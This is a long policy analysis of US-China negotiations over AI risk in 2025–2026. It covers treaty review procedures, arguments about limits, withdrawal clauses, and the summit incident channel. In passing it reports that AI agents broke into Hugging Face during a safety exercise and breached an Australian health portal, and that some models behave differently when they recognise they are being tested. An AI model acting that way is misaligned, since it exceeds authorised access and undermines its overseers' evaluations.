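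That order set up a classified process for judging models' cyber abilities, and developers may give the government up to 30 days' access before release. The Energy Department has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a top-secret setting since April 2024. American reviewers are therefore probably better prepared to judge terms about cyberattacks or nuclear weapons than terms about loss of control.

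The agencies would have different concerns. The National Security Agency both attacks and defends networks, so it might resist an incident clause that required it to reveal a software flaw it could exploit. The Commerce Department would hear from companies worried about their trade secrets. Putnam warns that if every agency sets the national position on the issue it cares about most, the resulting package will almost certainly be unacceptable to other countries.

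Officials must also follow the Circular 175 procedure, which dates from 1955. The State Department's *Negotiation and Conclusion* (2006) sets out the rules for treaties and other international agreements:

1. Before negotiating a treaty or another significant agreement, or even holding "exploratory discussions" about one with a foreign government, officials need written permission from the Secretary of State or someone the secretary has authorised.
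2. They request it in a memo, which the department's lawyers, its congressional office and any agency with a substantial interest must clear. The memo explains how they will consult Congress and whether the agreement would need new money or major new regulations.
3. Permission to negotiate does not include permission to sign, which requires a separate request unless the first one covered both.
4. If the agreement is in two languages, a language officer normally certifies that both texts have the same meaning in all substantive respects.

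A professor at a track two meeting needs none of this, but an American official who wrote down a compromise as Nitze did would risk breaking another rule in the manual, which forbids making proposals beyond the original authorisation without clearance. The language check would catch some faults in the unofficial texts, such as the mismatch between "may" and "will" in the Ditchley statement.

The Code of Federal Regulations (2022) requires other agencies to consult the Secretary of State before concluding an international agreement, and the Commerce Department has its own order applying the Circular 175 rules. So CAISI could discuss testing methods with a Chinese institute, but it could not bind the United States to use them on its own.

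Officials then have to decide what kind of agreement they want. The Senate's two-thirds rule for treaties lets 34 senators block one even if all 100 attend. This narrows the range of agreements the United States can ratify, so presidents may have to win over individual senators. Jimmy Carter's White House offered favours such as public works projects to gain votes for the Panama Canal Treaty. In Putnam's view, such favours matter only if they change how undecided people vote, whatever their total value.

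A president can also make a binding agreement under an existing treaty, under legislation or on his own constitutional authority. The State Department's criteria for choosing the form of an agreement include how much risk it carries for the whole nation, whether it would affect state laws and whether it would need new legislation. An incident channel between two government offices might need little from Congress. Allowing foreign inspectors into private data centres would be much harder to justify on the president's authority alone.

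Non-binding commitments do not need Senate approval, but the government must still send some of them to Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026) explains the Case-Zablocki Act, which Congress passed in 1972 because presidents were making agreements without its knowledge. A 2022 amendment also requires the State Department to send Congress the text of any non-binding instrument that could significantly affect foreign policy, or that either party's senior member on one of the two foreign affairs committees asks about in writing. The department sends these texts monthly and must publish many of them within about four months.

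The department has already reported a multilateral understanding on military AI under this rule. But the act exempts non-binding instruments made under the authority of the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies, and it is unclear whether the act covers oral ones. An incident channel between the two militaries might therefore not have to be reported, even if the same channel between two civilian offices would.

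The act gives Congress information but no veto, and compliance has been uneven. In June 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, recommended more timely and complete reporting. In August a federal judge let the publisher of Lawfare continue a lawsuit over texts that the department had allegedly published late or not at all.

### Review in Beijing

China's legislature has a formal role too. Under a law that still applies (People's Republic of China, 1990), the State Council, the country's central government, concludes treaties, and the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides whether to ratify them. According to the Organization for the Study of Treaty Law, the State Council can approve less significant agreements itself.

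China's State Council issued more detailed rules that took effect on 1 January 2023, according to China Justice Observer's *China Promulgates Regulations for Conclusion of International Treaties* (2022). The rules list ten types of treaty that must go to the Standing Committee. They also require officials to report any treaty involving vital national interests to the Communist Party's Central Committee before concluding it. A limit on AI development would almost certainly involve such interests, so the most important review would take place inside the party, before the legislature saw the text.

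The foreign ministry oversees treaty-making and usually speaks for China on AI abroad. But Asia Society finds that the ministry lacks the rank, budget and technical staff to direct the bodies that run AI policy at home. The internet regulator approves AI services, the planning commission and the industry ministry shape the industry, and the security ministries and the armed forces have their own interests. The military also has local groups that look for useful commercial breakthroughs and report them through military channels.

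Some of the most influential officials may never meet an American negotiator. Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, helps oversee the internet regulator through a party commission. Ding Xuexiang, a vice premier, is responsible for science and technology. Asia Society thinks the outcome will depend partly on who can explain the risks and benefits of advanced AI to Xi.

No body in China clearly has the authority to evaluate those risks. Shanghai AI Laboratory and other institutes can test models, but they cannot set national security policy. The China AI Safety and Development Association does not test models itself, although some of its members do. The closest thing to an official list of risks is a framework from the national cybersecurity standards committee, which updated it in September 2025. It covers loss of control and the misuse of AI for cyberattacks and for biological, chemical and nuclear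 weapons, and it includes a system for grading risks.

This gap could affect even a well-written proposal. If American experts suggested a threshold for dangerous biological abilities, Chinese leaders would need someone they trusted to tell them whether it was too high, too low or designed to hurt Chinese companies. Without such advice, the safest course for an official is to delay, or to accept wording too general to set a threshold.

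China's leaders face fewer formal votes than an American president, which should give them a larger win-set. But Putnam points out that a larger win-set weakens a government in bargaining, because a diplomat from an entrenched dictatorship cannot easily claim that he would accept an offer but people at home won't let him.

### Should the governments negotiate limits at all?

The reviewers also disagree about what official talks are for. *AI Dialogue with China*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, supports talks but opposes signing any limits, arguing that limits help the side that leaves or cheats. Its example of leaving is Japan, one of five naval powers that restricted their battleships in 1922. When Japan abandoned the limits in 1934, the others had spent years designing their navies around them. Its example of cheating is the Soviet Union, which signed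 the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and then secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history, while the states that complied did not know they were falling behind.

R Street thinks AI is vulnerable to both dangers. AI has no equivalent of a battleship's tonnage, which anyone can measure, and a research programme that breaks a treaty looks much like one that obeys it. A country that complied with the treaty could lose its lead and not find out until it was too late.

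These examples count more against some limits than others. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspection system, so its failure is weak evidence against limits that inspectors can check. The INF Treaty had inspections, and it did eliminate the missiles it banned. Japan had to give two years' notice under the naval treaty, so its rivals had some warning. A country can also fall behind a secret foreign programme without having signed anything. Still, R Street's argument is strong against limits on research or on what models can do, which are very hard to check, but weaker against limits on large data centres, which are much harder to hide.

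In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) propose talks without bargaining. Technical experts from both governments would meet regularly to share methods for testing models and reducing a short list of risks, such as cyberattacks and help with weapons. Neither government's safety measures would depend on what the other did. MacCarthy and Schonander borrow the term "parallel" actions from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment and cite the Lima pledge as a model. In their view, the two presidents negotiated the timing and setting of their announcement, but each already had his own reasons to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons.

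This would be much easier to approve at home, because nobody has to give anything up and Congress or a ministry has less to reject. Experts who work together for a few years might also build enough trust to discuss red lines later. If a better test catches a dangerous fault, a company has good reason to use it whatever its foreign rivals do.

Some safety measures take time or money, and a country may refuse to adopt them alone. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 8 September 2026 that the United States could not pause AI development "because the Chinese won't pause". Exchanging test methods does not solve that problem, but a mutual promise might if each side could check that the other was keeping it. Even the Lima pledge, which required little of either side, took about a year to negotiate.

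Chris McGuire, the former Biden official, argues for going further. MacCarthy and Schonander quote him as seeking agreements that would probably constrain Chinese AI development somewhat, in return for "modest constraints on U.S. AI capabilities". This can be consistent with his wish to keep the largest possible lead over China. If the most dangerous uses of AI threaten both countries, a small limit on American models may be worth accepting to get a similar limit on Chinese ones. MacCarthy and Schonander object that this treats the dialogue like an arms control negotiation, for which the two governments do not yet have enough trust.

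McGuire agrees with them that chip export controls should stay out of the talks. Singer, of the Carnegie Endowment, likewise rejects any deal in which the United States eases its controls on advanced chips and China promises stronger safety measures. China could keep using the chips after breaking its promise, and the chips would help it build the models that the promise was meant to make safer. China would also learn to demand concessions in return for safety measures that protect its own people. Members of Congress who want tighter controls would probably attack the whole agreement, including parts they might otherwise have accepted.

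Yet Putnam's theory explains why people keep returning to the idea. Chips are what China most wants from the United States, so excluding them from the talks removes the additional issue most likely to change Chinese minds. American negotiators would have to offer something else China values, such as a promise not to attack its data centres or a detailed briefing on an American AI accident. These are much smaller offers, so they may win only small concessions.

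To the Chinese government, a limit on frontier AI can look like a way to keep China behind. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) uses an estimate that the United States leads by about seven months, and the United States already restricts China's access to chips. If both countries stopped where they are, the Americans would keep their better models and everything they had learned from building them. They would also learn from inspections exactly how far behind China was. A Chinese strategist could reasonably conclude that the United States favored a limit because it was ahead.

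China's state broadcaster, CCTV, published a post around the start of September 2026 that many people read as China's conditions for talks. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) reports this reading. CCTV wanted the two sides to separate "a genuine security threat" from "merely technological competition", and said the United States should first show that its rules bind its own companies.

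The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank in Washington, replies that the second condition is mostly met. In 2026 the US government temporarily restricted the release of Anthropic's most advanced models but did not restrict Chinese open-weight models. The first condition is harder, because a limit can reduce a real danger and also preserve a lead.

The limit's effect on each country depends on its design. A freeze at each country's current level would keep China behind, but a common ceiling would stop the leader first and let the follower catch up. A ceiling on computing power would also restrict a country that already lacks chips less. It would not make the two sides equal, since the Americans could still train better models with the same computing power if their methods were better. It would address much of the Chinese objection, but it would also make American reviewers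 more suspicious.

The Center for American Progress wants the governments to discuss slowing the pace of development. It argues that researchers trying to keep advanced AI under control need time above all, which competition denies them. In its view the two governments do not have to trust each other, because each has a selfish reason to take part. The Communist Party wants to stay in power, and an uncontrollable American model could cause chaos in China as well. The think tank proposed an agenda of five items:

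- An emergency line for urgent AI safety concerns.
- A definition of a "genuine security threat", narrow at first.
- A working group on pacing, with a date for its next meeting.
- A joint declaration that both sides should publish research on keeping AI under control.
- A statement on loss of control by the two presidents.

None of these items limits development, so reviewers could accept the list without deciding whether they wanted a slower pace. That is a practical way to start, but it postpones the questions that would be hardest to agree on, such as what to slow, by how much and who would check. Officials who share Guest and Williams's worry that safety research can make models more capable would also resist the call to publish it. The Center for American Progress thinks publishing American safety research could be worthwhile even if China did not reciprocate, because Chinese developers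 might use the findings to make their models safer.

### A way out

Reviewers may accept a limit more readily if they know they can leave it. Finke expects governments' views of AI to change faster than their views on most subjects, so they will hesitate to accept terms that could trap them. A withdrawal clause lowers that risk. In the inspection example, B's ministries might accept six visits a year instead of five, enough to meet A's minimum, if the agreement ended after two years or if B could leave when inspectors abused their access.

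Finke examines a limit on the computing power that developers may use to train a model. He recommends that the limit last five years, during which a new organisation would propose the conditions for relaxing it. If the governments could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the limit for two years or let it end. Any country could leave earlier in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice.

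The four-month notice period is based on how quickly a data centre can be built. Finke imagines that a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips to match the leading members and starts building. The fastest anyone has built a major AI data centre so far is about four months, so a member that gave notice at once would be free of the limit by the time its new rival was ready. If no outsider could catch up, he would leave out the withdrawal clause.

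Reviewers disagree about how much notice a state should give before withdrawing, because some fear being trapped in the agreement and others fear a partner's sudden exit. Notice periods in earlier agreements range from three months in the Biological Weapons Convention to two years in the naval treaty. A short period makes joining less risky, but it also helps the kind of partner R Street warns about, one who prepares in secret and then leaves. Continuing inspections through the notice period would reduce this danger, as would requiring a state to explain why it is leaving, although other states may dispute its reasons. Many governments still do not recognise North Korea's 2003 withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

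Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state generally cannot withdraw from a treaty that has no withdrawal clause unless the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it. Cautious reviewers therefore have good reason to insist on such a clause.

Leaving an agreement also requires a domestic review. The U.S. State Department's manual requires written authority to end an agreement, after officials have considered the views of the relevant agencies. The *Law of the People's Republic of China on the Procedure* requires withdrawal to follow the same procedure as joining. A right to leave at four months' notice is less useful to a government whose ministries need six months to agree to use it.

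## What did leaders do with AI safety proposals in 2025 and 2026?

In October 2025 the American and Chinese delegations to the digital economy dialogue finished their Consensus Agreement, which makes recommendations on testing AI models and protecting data centres. At about the same time, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea and made a deal on soybeans, rare earths, fentanyl and tariffs. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on that deal lists how many tonnes of soybeans China would buy each year until 2028, but does not mention AI.

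Many people had expected Trump to revive the official AI dialogue after he returned to office. According to Geopolitechs, his government was lukewarm about it, and most negotiations touching on AI concerned chip export controls. By May 2026 the two governments had gone two years without formal talks on AI risks.

Some Chinese experts publicly asked for the talks to resume. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue* mentions two of them. At Davos in January 2026, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for official talks. At the Munich Security Conference in February, Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who had signed three of the IDAIS statements, urged cooperation on catastrophic risks.

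### Beijing, May 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. On 19 May Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for the Chinese foreign ministry, announced that the two presidents had agreed to launch a dialogue on AI between their governments. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the results, published on 17 May, lists 200 Boeing aircraft, at least $17 billion a year in farm exports, and new boards for trade and investment, but no AI dialogue. China published more about AI than the White House did, the reverse of what happened after Lima.

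American leaders confirmed the plan in interviews. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two governments would set up a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Trump was less definite, telling Fox News that it was hard to agree on guardrails "when we are competing with each other" before adding that he wanted some.

Bessent's aim was close to what the IDAIS scientists had asked for in London a month earlier. But in the same interview he talked about the sudden jump in ability of Mythos, a new model from the American developer Anthropic. CICIR, a Chinese think tank close to the government, also pointed to Mythos that week. Concern about Mythos in both countries explains the timing at least as well as the scientists' statement does.

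### Trade officials take over

Bessent expected the talks to begin within four to eight weeks, but they took about four months to begin. American and Chinese officials discussed AI on the weekend before Xi's visit to Washington in September. China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultations, which were then in their eighth round, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

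Diplomats and security officials led the 2024 Geneva talks. In 2026, the main American negotiator was the Treasury secretary, and China's commerce ministry announced the follow-up.

The change makes practical sense. The trade officials met regularly, while a separate AI dialogue had met once in two years. Bessent also had Trump's confidence and plenty to bargain with. But a quarrel over tariffs can now delay talks about AI accidents, and an official who handles both may treat a safety measure as a concession to trade for something else. The Treasury also has to get technical knowledge from elsewhere, such as CAISI in the Commerce Department. The delegations behind the Consensus Agreement had wanted talks on loss of control to be protected from trade disputes.

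### Washington, September 2026

Before Xi arrived, Trump wrote on social media that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same. AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) contrasts this with Xi's statement at the White House on 24 September that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI development under human control. According to China's readout of the talks, described in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026), Xi also proposed that the two sides jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI.

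The summit produced a continuing dialogue and an incident channel. Each government published its own text.

| Subject | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
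| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| What to call the technology | Both leaders agreed on "super intelligence" | Not on the list |

The Chinese text appears in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), which lists AI as the seventh item. The sentences on the dialogue and the channel are nearly identical in the two texts apart from the names, so officials probably negotiated them together.

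Neither text limits what anyone may build. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, wrote after the summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the United States had also asked the G20, a group of large economies, not to govern AI.

Separately, the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. An accident involving a military AI system could fall under either arrangement, so officials would need to know in advance which one to use.

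### One technology, two names

Trump disliked the term "artificial intelligence" and had begun calling the technology "super intelligence". After the summit he wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the new name. The Chinese foreign ministry neither confirmed nor denied this. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that the ministry said China "respects the US side's wording". This politely acknowledged the term without adopting it, and Chinese officials kept writing "AI".

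Researchers already use "superintelligence" only for systems much smarter than people, as does the draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. If American officials call all AI "super intelligence", a proposal to halt superintelligence could sound like a proposal to halt all AI, which would make it easier to dismiss.

The incident channel has the opposite problem, because someone who read "SI incidents" in the researchers' sense could argue that a break-in by an ordinary AI agent did not count. Neither government seems to want that reading, and a one-line definition would rule it out. Unlike Brookings and Tsinghua, which published parallel definitions, the two governments have parallel names but have published no definitions.

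### What the incident channel still needs

In the talks before the summit, American officials proposed alerts for AI incidents that amount to national security threats. The published text uses only the word "incidents". Dropping the threshold made the channel easier to approve, because no ministry in either country had to say what it would be willing to disclose, but officials may have to argue about the threshold during the first emergency. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is also unclear what notice each side would owe the other.

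VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, asked several experts what the channel between the two governments should cover. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested that an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country would be a likely trigger for using it. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

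These tests give different results when applied to particular cases, such as two incidents that VOA mentions. In July 2026, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. Australia later reported that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

| Case | Triolo's trigger: unauthorised access in either country | Chan's trigger: serious physical or economic harm | The American proposal: a national security threat |
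|---|---|---|---|
| The break-in at Hugging Face | Yes | Probably not | Open to argument |
| The breach of the Australian portal | No, because it happened in a third country | Probably not | Open to argument |
| An AI agent accidentally shuts down a Chinese hospital | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| A laboratory finds that its new model can design a dangerous virus, but nothing escapes | No | No | Possibly |

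Triolo's trigger would produce the most notices and is the easiest to check. Chan's trigger would spare officials many minor reports, but the harm may be clear only after the best time for a warning has passed. A national security test could cover the laboratory case, which may be the most dangerous of the four, but each government would decide whether its own laboratory's discovery qualified.

The governments also need to know who should receive the message. Melanie Sisson of Brookings distinguishes accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She thinks the two leaders should be told quickly about an incident affecting nuclear command. Triolo expects less serious incidents to go to technical staff in existing AI safety institutions or new regulatory bodies.

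Triolo says each government must require its large AI companies to report serious incidents at home before any of this can work. In May, Bessent said that everything American companies did with the government on AI safety was voluntary. To make reporting mandatory, the United States would therefore need a domestic rule that has little to do with China, and Trump has been reluctant to add rules for American developers.

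Triolo also thinks that the channel could survive periods of tension, depending on how well it protects sensitive information.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

Bessent gave the fullest official description of the dialogue on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He also wanted to prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

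Trump and Xi met for the third time that year on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made by AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Bessent counted this among the main achievements of Trump's trip.

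During the interview, he said at one point that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and at another that both sides agreed "no major military operation" should begin without a human. A drone that picks its own targets in the middle of a battle would break the first version of the rule. The second covers only the start of a major operation, so it would allow the drone to choose targets once a commander had ordered the attack.

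China has not publicly confirmed either version. According to the official account quoted in Global Times's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication on AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", but he did not mention military decisions. His statement is compatible with Bessent's claim but only weakly supports it, because Xi had said almost the same thing in Washington two months earlier.

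No written statement released after the talks mentioned the military understanding either, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither government has explained how it would work. After Lima, by contrast, both governments published the same English phrase about nuclear weapons. The Shenzhen rule would cover far more if it exists in the form Bessent described, but so far it is known only from one government's report of a conversation.

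A Chinese denial would have embarrassed Trump, and Xi had reasons to avoid that in a week when he wanted help with chip controls. The Chinese government's silence could therefore mean agreement, partial agreement or politeness.

It is also unclear whether the November round of the AI dialogue took place. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance it, and the presidents discussed AI there. But no public account from the following days appears to describe a separate session with its own delegations and agenda. Officials may have met without announcing it, or the two governments may count the presidents' conversation as the promised "exchange", since the September texts did not specify who had to attend.

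Neither government appears to have announced an office, staff or rules for the incident channel. Other parts of the relationship moved faster. The Board of Trade, which the presidents created in May, held its first meeting by video on 13 November, and officials were already planning a working group on agriculture.

### What the governments did at the same time

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced AI chips. The new rules cover remote access, in which a Chinese company rents computing power from a data centre abroad instead of buying the chips. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, in The Straits Times, reports that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures and that Bessent's department had helped to draft the rules.

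American supporters of the talks, such as Chris McGuire and Scott Singer, want to keep chip controls separate from safety, and the Trump administration has at least not offered to trade one for the other. Chinese negotiators find the separation harder to accept when the same American official handles both. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University warned in May that AI security should not become a general excuse for restricting civilian AI and cloud services. She thought China would exchange information about incidents and testing methods but would not submit to a framework that the United States alone had defined.

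Trump's own statements on AI regulation vary. In September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. In Shenzhen he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". On 20 November he told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails". *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) also quotes him as supporting "moderate regulations" that do not destroy "trillions of dollars of value". A narrow agreement between two governments could be consistent with all of these statements, but they give American officials little guidance on what it should contain.

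The American and Chinese militaries are meanwhile giving AI more to do. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said on 30 September that he would create an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before its opponents. Neither plan breaks a rule that a human must be involved, since giving someone four seconds to approve a strike would formally satisfy it. Liao worries that commanders under pressure will come to rely on whatever the machine recommends unless the two countries specify which decisions people must make.

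The United States has explicitly refused to slow AI development. Bessent said in September that it could not pause because China would not. The evidence for China's position is less direct. Trump claimed that China also wanted to leave AI alone, and in its early September post, the state broadcaster called for distinguishing real security threats from competition. Xi spoke of control and preventing misuse but did not offer to slow down. If each government is waiting for the other to move first, Bessent's reasoning will apply to both.

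### What became of the unofficial proposals

The table compares the main unofficial recommendations with what the two governments had announced by late November 2026. "Sequence only" means the proposal came before the official decision, but no public evidence shows that the proposal caused the decision.

| Unofficial proposal | Official outcome | Result | Evidence of influence |
|---|---|---|---|
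| Resume official talks on AI risks | Agreed in May, with a first session in September | Adopted | Sequence only |
| Notify each other of AI incidents | A channel with no published trigger, deadline or list of contents | Narrowed | Sequence only |
| Make testing methods compatible | Bessent expects an exchange of best practices | Narrowed | Sequence only, though he announced it to the National Committee |
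| Keep dangerous abilities from criminals and terrorists | Bessent's stated aim in May, but absent from the September texts | Narrowed | Sequence only |
| Settle what AI terms mean in both languages | Each government uses its own name for the technology | Renamed | None |
| Write detailed rules for AI in nuclear command | A broader military principle, which only the Americans have reported | Ignored | None |
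| Set red lines for what AI models may do | Nothing announced | Ignored | None |
| Ban cyberattacks on AI data centres | Nothing announced | Ignored | None |
| Protect talks on loss of control from other disputes | AI talks placed under the trade consultations | Ignored | None |
| Create an international body | American officials reject global governance of AI | Refused by the United States | None |
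| Limit or pause the training of new models | Bessent says the United States cannot pause | Refused by the United States | None |

Leaders kept the proposals for governments to talk or share information, but removed most of the detail. They dropped every proposal that would have restricted a developer, an army or an intelligence agency. They could leave most of these off the agenda without openly rejecting them, since no official had ever agreed to discuss them.

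The incident channel is the measure most likely to have come from unofficial talks. The IDAIS scientists asked for incident reporting in 2024, and Xiao Qian of Tsinghua proposed a communication mechanism for AI incidents on 12 May 2026, the day before Trump arrived in Beijing. But American officials proposed the version that the governments adopted, two months after the break-in at Hugging Face. Governments have used hotlines for dangerous accidents since the Cold War, so Treasury officials could have come up with the idea independently.

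Bessent's speech of 10 November is the closest thing to evidence that the Consensus Agreement influenced leaders. The agreement recommended compatible testing methods, and thirteen months later he promised an exchange on testing to an audience at the organisation that had published the agreement. He may have chosen that audience only because it cares about China. A draft of the speech, or a briefing the delegation gave his staff, would better show whether the agreement influenced him.

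### After the summits

Experts outside government responded to the September agreement by proposing smaller steps. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) describes a public discussion that Brookings held on 6 October. Chan suggested that the two governments begin with "selective sharing", discussing a few incidents, including ones already in the news, before they negotiate what each must disclose. This would postpone the argument over triggers, but the channel would start with information both sides already have.

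Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment wanted technical exchanges on problems that developers in both countries face, such as how to test a model that behaves differently once it recognises it is being tested, and how to build a closed test environment that keeps an AI agent inside. James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, was asked whether arms control was a suitable framework at this stage and replied, "The short answer is no." He thought the two sides saw the risks too differently and lacked the data such negotiations need, and he preferred to work on standards and guidelines.

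McGuire thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. Sisson did not expect a breakthrough in November either, but she believed even a modest agreement could support later ones.

Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. No AI proposal for that meeting has become public, and because the United States wants the G20 to stay out of governing AI, any result would probably come from a separate conversation between the two presidents. They agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for the relationship, which could give the AI dialogue a schedule. Trade is more urgent. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* puts the end of the tariff truce at 10 January 2027, and the officials who must extend it are also in charge of the AI talks.
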